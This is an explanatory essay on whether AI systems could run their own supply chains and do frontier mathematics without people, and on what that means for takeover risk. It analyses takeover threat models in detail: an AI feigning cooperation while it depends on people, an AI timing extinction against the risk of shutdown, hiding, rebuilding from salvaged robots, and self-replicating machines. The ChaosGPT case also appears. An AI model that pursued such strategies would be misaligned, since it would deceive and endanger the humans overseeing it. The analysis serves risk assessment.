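# Can AI systems reach robotics and frontier mathematics without human labour, and what would that change about takeover risk?

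## What it means for AI to do without human labour

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants depend on human labour, much of it physical. Miners dig quartz and metal ores, factory workers turn them into chips, engineers run power plants, technicians replace failed parts in data centres, and researchers choose what the next system should learn. How much of this work machines could take over is partly an economic question, but it also matters for AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm. Some accounts of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against people's will, assume that the machines could operate without people.

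*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human had died. "Indefinitely" here means until growth runs into hard physical limits. Today's AI systems don't meet this definition. If everyone died tonight, some data centres would run for a time, but then the power or cooling would fail and no robots would repair them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years.

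Cotra offered the term as a more concrete alternative to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, more or less met that definition. Cotra disagreed, but she did not find the disagreement very interesting, because readers take phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" to mean very different things. They are less likely to misunderstand each other about whether machines can run the mines.

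An AI population without human labour would have to keep running, expand and adapt. To keep running, it would need robots to maintain and repair its equipment and eventually replace it. It could expand for a while on existing hardware by making its code more efficient or by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, so that more copies fit on each chip. Once those savings ran out, further growth would require mining high-purity quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power stations. To adapt, it would have to find substitutes when a fuel or mineral ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from its own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

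That need to adapt makes the definition stricter than it first sounds. A population that could copy itself for thirty years with known technology would still fail if it then ran out of some metal and had no idea what to use instead. Cotra accepts this, and expects that indefinite growth would take new science well beyond what people know. But she does not require the population to design more capable successors, although she expects that it would.

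An earlier inventory, Yamakawa's *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), is longer but less reliable. It names 21 technologies in five groups: hardware upkeep and replication, resource management, sensing, learning, and communication. Some entries, such as self-diagnosis and the supply of spare parts, are useful reminders. But Yamakawa drew up the list in dialogue with ChatGPT and then asked several language models to rate the difficulty of each item. The headline estimate, that full independence could take more than a century with the technology of the time, therefore mostly reflects what chatbots produced in 2024. Yamakawa's three levels of human help are more useful: people on site, people who steer and supply from a distance, and no people.

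### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a single, late threshold that automation approaches gradually. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) offers a scale for measuring this progress, based on two thought experiments about a sector of the economy. One considers how far output would fall if the sector lost all its people, and the other how far it would fall if the sector lost all its machines instead.

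Her example is farming. She thinks yields would probably drop by well over 90% without tractors, tillers and weeders. Without people, they would drop by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. So a sector can depend on machines for nearly all its output and still produce nothing without people.

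Write *H* for the share of output that a sector loses when the people go, and *M* for the share that it loses when the machines go. Cotra's three levels are then:

- Adequacy: *H* is below 100%. Machines alone produce something, however little.
- Parity: *M* is greater than *H*. Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: *H* is below zero. Output would rise if the people left.

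Since *M* cannot exceed 100%, any sector at parity has already reached adequacy. Farming has not reached adequacy, parity or supremacy. Chess has reached supremacy. A person playing alongside a chess program can hold a draw against another program only by accepting every move their own program chooses, so the person adds nothing to the play but still uses resources such as food.

Cotra applies the scale to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the others, which gives six milestones.

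| | AI research (designing and training better AI systems) | AI production (mines, chip factories, their equipment, power, data centres) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no researchers, models would still improve, perhaps very slowly | With no workers, the chain would still turn out some chips and power |
| Parity | Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI systems and robots would cut output more than losing the workers |
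| Supremacy | Progress would speed up without the researchers | Output would rise without the workers |

In April 2026 Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy. She thought that if AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had to replace every researcher and engineer, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over years. It would also be hard to notice when AI research reached adequacy, because no company hands its research to systems that can only just do it.

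Heavy use of AI does not show that a company can do without human labour. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Both observations bear on *M*, the loss from removing the machines, but adequacy depends on *H*. A company whose people write no code could still come to a halt without them.

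Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency but does not guarantee it. A production chain running at 1% of its former output would be adequate, but if its chips and robots wore out faster than it replaced them, eventually none would be left. It is also unclear where the chain ends. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that chips need ores and ores need transport, so it soon becomes hard to separate the AI industry from the rest of the economy. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to do the thousands of small upstream jobs that nobody has much reason to automate one by one.

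### Capability, deployment and rented computers

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, has defined AGI by almost the same thought experiment as Cotra's. In his version, as Coinlive reports it, all the people vanish, the AI goes into robot bodies, and it must keep civilisation going. Because this version supplies the robot bodies, it tests only capability, while Cotra's also requires that enough robots be in the right places on the day the people disappear. Cotra gives the example of an AI system that could build and maintain power plants through robots, in a world where people still do that work. If everyone died, the system might not get the robots built before the grid failed.

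Cotra is willing to include deployment in the definition because she expects it to follow soon after capability. She argues that once AI systems can do every part of their own production, AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to let them. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years, partly because earlier systems would already have automated much of the production chain.

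Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has seen that gap persist at Starship, a company whose robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he reported on the company six years before his conversation with Cotra, the robots worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't. Lee cannot say exactly why; he suspects some mix of reliability, the labour of maintaining the robots, and thin margins. Collier objected that there is much more money in automating a chip factory than in delivering lunch. That seems right, although Lee was unsure whether people are what limits a chip factory's output. The Starship case shows that a machine can work and still spread slowly for mundane reasons, though it does not refute Cotra.

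Software that keeps itself running on other people's computers has neither the capability nor the deployment needed to do without human labour. Researchers have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the chips it finds there. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls it self-sustaining in *Import AI 467*, but people still power, cool and repair every machine it occupies. In a later issue, *Import AI 480*, Clark (2026) imagines an AI system established on stolen computing power and notes that, to do anything in the physical world, it would need robots or people willing to work for it. An AI system that paid its own cloud bills would also depend on human labour, which it would be buying through those bills.

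### Why mathematics and robotics

Nobody can carry out the thought experiment in practice, and AI production is too large to test as a whole. Research mathematics and robotics are useful tests because they place heavy demands on different abilities.

Proving a new theorem requires an idea that nobody has had before, but it doesn't require a laboratory, materials or a body, because nobody has to find out how a physical object behaves. Software can also check every step of the proof if it is written in the programming language Lean. Clark relays an example from Physical Superintelligence, a start-up that ran an unreleased Anthropic model on a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The company says that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it.

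In robotics the idea is often trivial, such as putting a box on a shelf, and the hard part is doing it repeatedly in surroundings that keep changing. Lee remarks that dancing, which people find hard, is fairly easy for robots, while picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Rare failures matter too. He recalls that ten years ago the driverless-taxi company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means cutting errors a hundredfold.

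Progress on the two has been uneven. Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* describes the digital revolution in machine intelligence as thoroughly under way and the physical one as barely begun, though the piece launches a policy project that wants fewer legal obstacles to robots. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Mathematics is about as clean as work gets. Much of AI production, such as keeping a chip factory running when things go wrong, is messy in ways that proving a theorem or putting a box on a shelf doesn't fully test, so success at both would still leave some doubt about whether AI could do without human labour.

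Bootstrapping means using abilities a system already has to gain ones it lacks, without new human labour. Here it means going from passing the first test, on ideas, to passing the second, on reliable physical work. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects automated AI research to produce systems that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. She expects those systems to learn robot control, mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking, after which the remaining work is mainly to install them in enough places and build enough machines for them to operate.

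Engineers use the word in an older, industrial sense. Clark summarises a 2016 paper in which researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center planned a self-sustaining robotic industry on the Moon. People would launch between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment, which could not at first reproduce itself. It would start by making gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, then move on to plastics and more advanced materials. Only the last of several generations of equipment would make all of its own electronics. The researchers thought a few decades would be enough. Even people who already had the knowledge would have to build this industry one generation of machines at a time. Similarly, an AI system that had learned everything about chipmaking would still need a chip factory.

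### What people still supply

People contribute four things to this chain that machines would have to replace: goals and problems, checking, tacit knowledge, and hands.

Somebody has to decide what is worth doing. In the quantum computing case, the conjecture had been open since 2008, and the company's staff then set the system to work on related problems. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra leaves this role to people even when she pictures AI research as almost fully automated. Researchers set a broad aim, such as algorithms that learn from less data, and thousands of agents run the experiments. Setting the aim can take a long time. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* recounts how a software company that lost its largest customer spent months in discussion before settling on a new course, built around what had been a minor detail of its original product.

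Mathematics has its greatest advantage in checking, because Lean can verify formal proofs automatically, and some programming shares this advantage. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, limits its claim to software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to verify. A lot of AI research can't be checked automatically. For instance, safety teams have to judge whether a newly trained model will cause harm, and no program can give them a definitive answer.

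Tacit knowledge is know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. To show how much it matters, Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks it quite possible that restarting the factories would take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of that knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable, and that sufficiently capable systems could recover the rest as a newcomer would, by reading, doing the job badly at first, and experimenting. That trial and error would work only if the supply chain survived long enough, which is less of a worry if people are still alive and running it in the meantime.

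The last kind of labour, hands, covers physical tasks from replacing a cable at the top of a telephone pole to carrying a box of parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and a person to do the rest, often in a particular mine or crawl space with no one else nearby. Cotra and Lee also discuss a society in which AI systems make all the decisions and people wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. These people would need no expertise, but the AI systems still could not survive without them.

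## The argument that extinction requires self-sufficient AI

Since today's AI systems could not outlast their human maintainers for long, several writers have concluded that AI systems would have no reason to wipe out humanity until machines could replace human labour. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems run on hardware that needs power and wears out.
2. People supply the power, and they repair and replace the hardware.
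3. An AI system with aims for the distant future can achieve them only if it, or some other system that shares them, keeps running.
4. If everyone died before machines could do the work in premise 2, all AI systems would stop for good.
5. So an AI system with such aims, if it understood its position, would not kill everyone until machines could take over.

Cotra writes that AI systems that wiped out every last person before becoming self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". The research group AI Impacts makes the case at more length, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict, and that in a society like today's, killing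 everyone would be suicide for the AI.

Much of the debate is on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. One post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, argues that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots, but would need them to run a world without people. Another, *AI alignment*, lists the workers that robots would first have to replace, including truckers, mechanics, road menders and chipmakers.

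The first two premises are true today. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU, the chip that runs most AI systems, at five to seven years, though others think well-kept chips could last for decades. Only a few firms can do each step of making a replacement, and much of the know-how is tacit. But the second premise will weaken as machines take over more of the work, and even now it covers only the people who do that work. An AI system could kill most of humanity and spare the workers it needed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts post, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), expects that the easiest path to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need cooperation from everyone with the relevant skills, all over the world,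 not just from those who were easiest to persuade. That objection is fair for today's supply chain, but it weakens as the chain needs fewer workers.

### An AI that doesn't need to survive

The third premise applies only to systems with long-term aims. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that if a system lacks such aims, the usual reason to expect it to kill everyone no longer applies either. That reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful for very different goals. A system whose only goal is to finish today's task has little use for the whole planet's resources.

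This reply works against an AI that kills people because they are in the way, but not against one whose goal is to kill them. That AI could achieve its goal even if it stopped working a week later. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide. People could also give an AI this goal, so it wouldn't need to arrive at it by its own reasoning. In 2023 somebody told ChaosGPT, a program built on an OpenAI model, to destroy humanity, though it achieved nothing. One anonymous LessWrong commenter claims to routinely test new open models by instructing them to escape and take over the world, and guesses that tens of thousands of others do the same. There is no evidence for that number, but even a few such people would make the third premise unreliable.

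There is also a separate reason to think that even a suicidal AI would need to outlast its human maintainers. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Isolated communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. An AI would therefore have to keep hunting for survivors after society had begun to collapse, and the team lists the ability to continue without human support as one of four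 things it would need. The others are the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.

This largely closes the gap in the third premise, because some people would probably survive if the AI stopped running when the power grid failed. But one of the team's own scenarios looks like an exception. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons would make the Earth uninhabitable. Once released, the gases would keep warming the planet whether or not the AI was still running, so this scenario may not need the fourth ability. It would still require huge industrial production that nobody noticed or stopped, and for now people would have to do much of that work.

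### Acting too early

An AI system that wants to survive might still misjudge when it can do without people. AI Impacts argues that such a system couldn't be confident of running its own supply chain until it had tried. Having robots with hands as good as a person's would not be enough, since most people have such hands and cannot make a computer chip. A careful system would therefore practise first, and people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to see whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its goals.

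One commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that any system able to kill everyone in an instant must be a very good planner, so it would already have secured its independence. The same commenter is not certain of this, because AI systems so far have combined superhuman performance in narrow areas with failures that no human would make. Another commenter describes a scenario that they compare to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. A successor to ChaosGPT plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes a large share of the world's computing power, communications and electricity, and does enormous damage. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is available to provide it, and the AI gradually fails too.

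This is probably the most worrying way the argument could fail, because it requires less capable AI than a successful takeover and so could happen sooner. It would be less likely to cause extinction, for the reasons the RAND team gives, but the argument would still have failed if only a million people survived.

A system might also understand the danger and act early anyway. Suppose that *p* is the chance that it could survive and rebuild after killing everyone now, and *q* is the chance that, if it waited, it would become self-sufficient and still be free to act. If both routes lead to the same result, waiting is better only when *q* is greater than *p*. The argument assumes that *p* is practically zero, so it favours waiting. But *q* could also be very small, for instance if the developers were about to shut the system down. If *q* were 1% and *p* were 2%, acting now would be better than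 waiting. A system in that position would have other options, such as hiding or bargaining, and these might well be better than both.

Competition between AI systems also affects *q*. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans*, another LessWrong post, argues that building a robot industry takes so long that other AI systems would appear in the meantime, and that some of them would have reasons to protect people. The post may be right that this is reassuring, but a system that expected such rivals would also gain less by waiting.

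### Rebuilding from a small base

The fourth premise, that AI systems would stop for good, is weaker than it looks. If everyone died, vast numbers of chips, solar panels, vehicles and spare parts would remain. One LessWrong commenter argues that AI systems "only need one working place to bootstrap from", and gives the example of a data centre connected directly to its own nuclear power station. It might not matter much there if the wider grid collapsed.

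Guesses about the smallest workable base vary widely. Another commenter suggests a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. The commenter thinks this would be fairly easy to assemble once AI was more integrated into the economy, but quite hard within a year because good enough robots didn't exist. The same person also imagines being uploaded into a computer after everyone else had died, with control of any ten thousand existing robots, and doubts it would be easy to last more than a few years and eventually make new chips. Today's robots are much less capable than people, which explains some of the difference between a few dozen and ten thousand. Neither number comes from an engineering study.

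The smallest proposal starts with one robot, a roomful of equipment and a roof covered in solar panels. The AI system uses the robot to build a crude second one from salvaged car parts. Those two build two more, and after ten doublings there are 1,024 robots. At the beginning, one bad fall could end the project, so it would be much safer to start with a factory that already held a thousand robots.

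A sceptic objects that each round of copying would lose reliability and dexterity, and would wear out the original robot. If every generation worked 90% as well as the one that built it, the tenth would work about 39% as well as the first, and the process would probably have stalled long before then. This decline isn't inevitable, since people have often used crude tools to make more precise ones, and salvaged motors would still be factory-made. Defenders of the idea point out that students have built a robot for about $20,000 that can cook a meal without having fingers. But a person was steering that robot remotely, and cooking a meal is much easier than building another robot. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose robot can make a working copy of itself out of scrap.

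Electricity is a smaller obstacle. In one long LessWrong exchange, a sceptic argued that the grid would fail within days and that an AI would lose power within two weeks. The other participant replied that the example had used solar panels not connected to the grid. Home panels often shut down when the grid does, but a competent electrician could get round that with car batteries and some wiring. The sceptic then agreed that such a system could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly. Earlier in the exchange, the sceptic had guessed that AI systems that took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to be able to keep producing robots.

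New chips would be much harder to get than power. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography, which projects a whole pattern onto the silicon at once and needs some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron-beam lithography instead draws the pattern with a narrow beam. It is far slower, but one of the commenters believes the machines are much easier to build, and suggests that an AI with plenty of time could fill warehouses with millions of them. Human companies have designed their supply chains to be cheap, so we can't infer from the complexity of those chains how simple one could be. An AI civilisation would also not need to rebuild the large part of the economy that feeds, houses and entertains people.

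Whether salvaged chips would last until the AI could build a chip factory depends partly on how much computing a robot needs. If controlling one robot took ten thousand high-end GPUs, the AI would run short of chips before it had enough robots to build the factory. The supply would be ample if the computer from a self-driving car could control a robot, as one commenter suggests.

Given these points, the fourth premise describes a risk rather than a certainty. Killing everyone early would be a gamble with poor odds for the AI, and an AI with other ways to get what it wanted would still do better to wait. AI Impacts opens its post by describing early extinction as "suicide" for the AI, but ends with a similar position to this one, describing it as a risk of self-destruction.

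### Machines the size of bacteria

All the rebuilding scenarios above rely on familiar kinds of robots and factories, but living things reproduce without either. An algal cell, which can be a few thousandths of a millimetre across, uses sunlight and common materials to copy itself, with no supply chain. If an AI system could design machines that reproduced like algae and could also manufacture things and run software, it might never need robots.

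*One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* quotes Yudkowsky's best-known version of this idea. An AI sends DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and pays or persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds more capable machines. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* explains that such technology would suit a hostile AI well because the AI could develop it within weeks and keep it hidden until the last moment. Other countries would see a conventional robot industry growing, however, and could attack it before it was finished.

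In her conversation with Lee, Cotra imagines a slower route, in which superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than any person) direct people and robots in biology laboratories until the work produces small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks this could happen before robots are good enough to run the AI supply chain, and finds it hard to justify giving it a very low probability. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably work something out, but thinks it might need a fundamentally different technology that would take decades to develop. He compares this with flight, where people build excellent aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a machine with both a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch.

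The main disagreement between them is over how quickly very intelligent systems could discover radically new technology. If slow thinking causes most of the delay in research, faster thinkers could remove that delay. If most of the delay comes from waiting for experiments, which can't run faster than the chemistry or cell growth involved, more intelligence would help only by reducing the number of experiments needed.

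The answer also depends on the kind of machine. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed rigid machines assembled atom by atom from diamond-like material. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the critic Émile Torres has called the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" "patently ridiculous". The precision required is a better reason for doubt. One LessWrong commenter recalls that Drexler's calculations involve systems of about 10^15 atoms with very low error rates, while real attempts at this kind of assembly since the 1990s have put more than 80% of atoms in the wrong place. The commenter is citing these numbers from memory, but the gap is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. Even one mistake per trillion atoms would leave about a thousand faults in a system of that size.

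Engineered biology is more promising because cells already build complicated structures in warm, wet and constantly jostling surroundings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* says this approach works with the physics at that scale, and adds that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, which turned out to be far easier than it had seemed. The commenter also identifies the main weakness, which is that biology offers no obvious way to make GPUs. Engineered cells might collect energy or produce materials, but today's AI systems would still need chips.

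*AI-kills-everyone scenarios* goes further and claims that AI computations cannot move into biological material at all. That seems too strong, because brains compute. A LessWrong commenter argues from this fact that brain-like computers grown in vats must be possible. They may well be, but nobody knows whether an AI system could move its software onto one, or how long the research would take.

It is also unclear whether people could detect and stop the machines in time. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* argues that each tiny machine would be too small to run an advanced AI, so the AI would have to control them from ordinary computers, and people would notice and respond before the machines could replace human infrastructure. A reader replies that the machines might spread too fast to contain. Since the machines don't exist, neither side can say how fast they would grow. Yudkowsky seems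 to rely on the idea less than he used to. According to the commenter who raised the problem of GPUs, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, no longer treats exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat.

This route doesn't refute the argument, because an AI that cared about its future would still have to become independent before it killed everyone. But it would make independence much harder to anticipate. People counting humanoid robots and automated mines could miss a self-sufficient AI population that grew out of a few laboratories.

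### What dependence rules out

Where the argument holds, AI must become self-sufficient before it can cause human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, points out that an AI with lasting control could take as long as it liked to automate the economy, and the people whose work kept it running would be unable to stop it. On this view, the decisive event is the loss of control, which could happen while machines still relied on human labour.

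Depending on humans also gives an AI system with hostile aims a reason to become self-sufficient. Uber, for example, relied entirely on human drivers and still spent years trying to develop driverless cars. *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* predicts that advanced AI will prefer to cooperate, since people will provide hardware and maintenance in exchange for useful work. One reader replies that an unfriendly AI would cooperate just as willingly, while checking at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. Good behaviour while an AI depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

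The argument makes self-sufficiency a condition only for human extinction, and only for AI systems that have long-term aims and judge their own readiness well, so it does not guarantee safety in general. Cotra warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place, and finds the argument more useful as a guide to what to watch for. If a near-term model did try to take over, she would expect it to take steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could try to detect.

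## Benchmark tests of research mathematics

To be self-sufficient, an AI population would need both robots and the ability to solve unsolved problems, such as finding a substitute for a metal that had run out. Research mathematics offers the cleanest measurements of this ability, and the results have changed very quickly since mid-2025.

The best-known test is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. More than 70 mathematicians helped create it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the Tier 4 problems as short research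 projects, and Epoch AI thought AI systems might not solve some of them for decades.

A model can write out its reasoning and run small programs before it submits a program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is right. Such answers are easy to mark, but this format could reward guessing, so the problems must be "guessproof", meaning that a solver should have little chance of finding the answer without doing the mathematics. This rules out yes-or-no questions. A model could still find the right number by spotting a pattern in computer experiments, without knowing how to prove it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that it is not obvious how far such tests measure mathematical reasoning.

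Epoch AI uses unpublished problems and keeps all but twelve private to stop solutions leaking into training data. This protection is weaker against OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. That access became controversial after OpenAI's o3 model scored highly. *Thinking Machines* reports that OpenAI had held nearly all the problems and solutions, with 50 problems kept back for independent testing, and that only a verbal agreement barred it from training on the material it held.

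### The Tier 4 record

The best Tier 4 score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, or two or three problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In May 2026 a system called AI co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 private problems, or 48%. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. In September, according to QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. By then Tier 4 had 43 problems, two of them public, so the score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish better systems from worse ones.

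These three scores are not strictly comparable, mainly because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark between the second and the third. Before the correction, a system could solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong. Epoch AI announced on 11 May, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

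The errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if a perfect system had lost the point on every faulty Tier 4 problem, it would have scored about 60% on the old version, and the best system at launch scored about 5%. The correction may also have slightly inflated AI scores, since a review that starts from errors flagged by AI is more likely to find mistakes that lowered those scores than ones that raised them. Computing limits also differed: Epoch AI normally stops a model at a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while the AI co-mathematician had no limit.

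OpenAI's access to the benchmark is a harder concern to dismiss, because its own model set the record. Tests on unsolved problems address this concern best, because there are no known solutions to leak.

### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Of these, 652 were still open when Bloom and Epoch AI built the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark in August 2026. Many of the open problems are obscure, and some of those that AI systems had solved needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom therefore picked 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

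The first problem on the list concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller largest number. For a set of *n* numbers, starting at 1 and doubling each time gives a largest number of half of 2^*n*. By the time of the benchmark, mathematicians had reduced this to about 0.22 times 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. He raised the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem.

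*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A separate program checks that the system has proved exactly the right statement, without altering a definition or assuming the result. The system has no internet access, but it has 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

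A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to 5.

| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all selections from a set have different totals, its largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^*n* | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
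| 74 | A network can need infinitely many colours even if every finite part almost needs only two | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Sums of pairs from a large set of numbers must involve many different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every branching tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how many links some kind of network can avoid a pattern with | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

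Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the disproof. Their software used a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, so it let Astra spend nearly twice the intended budget. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced three more solutions. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again. But Epoch AI also ran Astra on 56 of the unsolved problems two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. This suggests that most of the list was beyond Astra at these budgets, rather than that Astra was unlucky.

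The requirement for a Lean proof probably lowers the scores, because a model might find the right idea but run out of money before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem about unit distances. OpenAI's solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

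By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, many of them in a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. The count includes solutions found outside the test and without its budget, so it is not a benchmark score. It is still striking, because Bloom had estimated that AI systems had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark began.

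### Problems with a checkable answer

Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, doesn't use Lean. The solutions are hard to find, but specially written programs can check them. One problem is to find a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with plus and minus ones, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are far too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can check one quickly.

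The set had 50 problems by the end of July 2026. Three mathematicians, including Bloom, review the proposals, and a problem must be at least "moderately interesting", meaning it is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. The three higher grades are a solid result, a major advance and a breakthrough that most mathematicians would want to hear about. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that the format excludes many important questions, because most proofs don't produce an object that a program can check. It also guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and failing on one of those is not evidence of a weakness in an AI system.

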